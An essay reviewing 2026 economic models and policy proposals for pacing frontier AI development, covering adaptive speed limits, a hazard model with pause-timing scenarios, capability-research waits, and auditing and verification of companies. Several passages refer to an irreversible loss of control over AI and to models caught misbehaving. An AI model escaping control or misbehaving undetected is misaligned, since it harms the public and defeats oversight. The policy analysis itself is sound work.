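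Keeping the option to slow AI development depends partly on having people who can check what companies are doing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes auditors with extensive access to AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, and a government office that can measure what models can do. It argues that the US government could order a slowdown today with little setup, but that preparation would make one cheaper and more effective. It also warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, and that this would be harder to do with a limit on computing power that applies equally to every company.

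### A speed limit that responds to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what form a rule should take when the developer knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. In their model, the developer chooses how far to scale up the technology at each date and can never scale back down. It learns more as the scale grows, and also as time passes at the same scale. Learning some facts takes both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears only after years of wide use.

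The technology is either good or bad, and a larger scale increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad. The developer wants roughly what society wants but is more willing to take risks, because it receives an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how much more willing the developer is to take risks, or what the developer has learned privately.

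The regulator can use any scheme of taxes, subsidies and bans that depends on how far the technology has gone and on the regulator's own evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo start with the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. They use that path to cap the technology's scale at each date. The developer pays nothing below the cap and may go as slowly as it likes, but it may not exceed the cap. They call this an adaptive speed limit because the cap at each date depends on the regulator's evidence so far.

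Their first theorem is that no scheme has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. A scheme's guarantee is how well society would do under it if the developer's private knowledge and appetite for risk were as unfavourable as possible.

A simplified version of the dam shows why. Suppose a private company counts only half of any loss. It expects 4 from building now and 3.6 from waiting for the fish study, which is right four times in five, so it would build now. Society would get 2 from building now and 3.2 from waiting. Under a speed limit, the cap stays at zero until the study is finished, then rises to the whole dam if the result is reassuring and stays at zero if it is a warning.

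If the company knows only what the study shows, society gets 3.2. No scheme can guarantee more, since the government could do no better if it ran the project itself. If the company has privately found out which kind of river it is, it will abandon the bad dams that the study missed, because even half the loss is enough to deter it, and society gets 4. The general proof relies on the same point: because the developer is more eager to proceed than society, any news bad enough to make it hold back would also have made a well-informed regulator hold back.

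The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its plan. A scheme is time-consistent if, whatever has happened, the regulator can't replace the rest of it with an alternative that does at least as well against every possible developer and better against some. A scheme can fail this test if a developer knows that future rules are negotiable and changes its pace to influence them. It can also fail if the regulator discovers that a case it had guarded against is impossible, or loses its reason to enforce the scheme once the technology has spread.

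Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent scheme with the best guarantee. A regulator could, without lowering the guarantee, add a bonus for developers who reach the cap, but it would later want to cancel the bonus because the bonus gives developers a reason to carry on after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), gave a different rule. In its model, the developer learns only by doing, and the best scheme is a fixed fee for starting research, no further tax, and a hard quota on the total amount. They compare this to a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test a product within set limits. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for financial technology. The earlier scheme includes a fee because its regulator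 values revenue, while the regulator in the 2026 paper counts only the effects of the technology.

The quota protects against a problem called weak optimism. If harms are rare but extreme, each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident. The developer may stay just confident enough to continue when society, with the same beliefs, would prefer to stop. An ordinary tax on each unit of research can then allow unlimited losses. The quota can rise or fall, but only when the regulator's own beliefs about safety change.

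These guarantees cover what the developer might know or want, but not the regulator's mistakes, such as trusting a bad fish study. The theorems also assume that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, that there is only one developer, and that the developer is never more cautious than society. The last assumption is needed because a cap can't make an overcautious developer go faster.

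The theorems don't determine how strict the cap should be, and a regulator sure that AI was safe would set one that never slowed anyone down. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. They wrote this in early June 2026, before the incidents of that summer.

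The model can also include safety work by letting a bad technology become good over time. The regulator then gains from waiting both because it learns and because the technology improves, and a speed limit is still the best kind of rule.

### When slowing down adds danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much protection the extra time would provide. Following Bostrom, he separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it is the same however slowly developers take the step. A dam, similarly, can fail when engineers first fill it (step hazard) or in any year afterwards (state hazard).

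Let F be capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the dangerous period, and t′(F) the number of months spent per unit of capability. Without any safety research, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where h is the state hazard per month and k the step hazard per unit of capability. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going more slowly raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

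Suppose a developer builds six models in a year, each new model adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, and each month of operation adds 0.01. The total is 0.24. If the developer builds the same six models over two years, the total is 0.36. The slower pace is safer only if safety research during the extra year cuts the hazard by more than a third.

Gan uses this model to test whether a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is that the monthly hazard will not exceed a ceiling. The second is that development will reach each level of capability at most 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. The regulator has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be.

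Gan takes the main inputs for his numerical scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control during that time. He then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, a figure also taken from the example.

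At full capability and without protection, the model in this scenario has a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times to reach the ceiling. That would take at least 17 of the 30 months allowed by the deadline, even with all of the developer's computing power. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

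He also describes a plan that does keep them. The developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the original development schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The table gives productivity relative to Gan's assumed value. The last two rows show the plan at 0.69 and a cheaper variant at 1.

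| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Loss of five-year services | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The 8 percent compares with 75 percent at full speed. The 13 percent is an average over five years, and customers would get no service for the first 30 months. A regulator with better evidence that safety research works could choose the cheaper plan, so measuring how productive safety research is has value even before any danger appears.

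These figures follow from the inputs and are not forecasts. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would scale down the ceiling too and leave the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged. The plan is more sensitive to whether lessons from early models still protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge stops applying as capability rises, even the productivity Gan assumes is too low for the plan to work. He also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and that the danger ends when the 18 months of development end.

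If safety research achieved nothing, most of the ways of slowing down that Gan considers would be harmful. In that scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do AI research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

The timing of a pause also matters, because the latest model keeps running while training stops. If development continues at full speed, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three of the 18 months. Assuming the usual amount of safety research and a return to the old pace of development afterwards, a short pause lowers the risk if it starts before about month 16 and raises it if it starts later. A regulator that might have to act late therefore needs the power to withdraw a model as well as to stop the training of the next one.

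### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals are meant to make a later slowdown possible. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This is sound option reasoning, since governments would build the tools now and decide whether to use them when they know more.

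Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments build the capacity to regulate well later. They treat regulation itself as a step to delay until people know more. That makes sense while companies can reverse most of their releases. But if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model before the new capacity is ready, the government can no longer use the option it was building. The strategy therefore needs an exception for the few steps that nobody can undo.

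Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rightly ties the value of delay to what people would learn from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to show the faults that matter, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes that today's models can teach researchers so much that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The size of that benefit is his judgement, and nobody has measured it.

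Sam Altman has said companies may have to slow down for a different reason, to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The benefit of that delay is postponement value, because it doesn't depend on learning anything new about AI.

The AI Futures Project sets out four rules the government could impose on AI companies. It could stop them from improving their best models, require them to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, or bar them from doing AI research with models less than nine months old. It could also cap the risk each company creates, for example at 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers this last option the best and the hardest to run well. It responds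 most directly to evidence of danger, because a company with a strong safety case could continue, while one that caught its model misbehaving would have to act.

The example cap is loose, as the group admits. If three companies each ran at the cap for 30 months, together they would have an almost 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the actual risk is far lower because the hazard stays well below the cap most of the time.

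In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which rejects stopping or pausing AI development but proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

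Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver should stop. If there are six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

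A short wait is easy to justify, however, because it gives up so little of the benefit. If the dam's early gain of 1 is spread over ten years, a 14-day delay is worthwhile when it has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a bad river. The stronger criticism is that a much longer wait might pass the same test. Amodei's limit is also simpler than Koh and Sanguanmoo's, because it sets a number of days, while theirs changes with the evidence. Anthropic's wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The limit would be much closer to an adaptive one if test results during the wait determined when it ended.

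### Self-interest and verification

Companies that ask for a slowdown may gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. A limit on all developers would help the leading company stay ahead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

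This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would be wrong. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's scheme, the regulator sets the cap from its own evidence, so the developer's motives don't matter as long as the regulator can get evidence that the company hasn't selected. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that governments need institutions that can evaluate the most advanced systems.

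The United States has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits may produce useful evidence, but a voluntary accord doesn't give outsiders the power to act on it.

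Any mandatory limit would need inspectors who can tell whether companies are obeying it. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. It proposes making companies publish nearly everything they produce with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used that computing power to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could read. A cap on risk is harder to check, because assessors must estimate the danger itself while companies press them for low estimates. Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, would help with both problems.

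Verification between countries is further off. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each government could use a hotline to warn the other, but not to check whether the other had stopped.

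The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could begin alone, because a domestic slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with less advanced American work to copy or steal. It suggests setting the first risk limit at a level the country could meet without China's cooperation. The government would then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.
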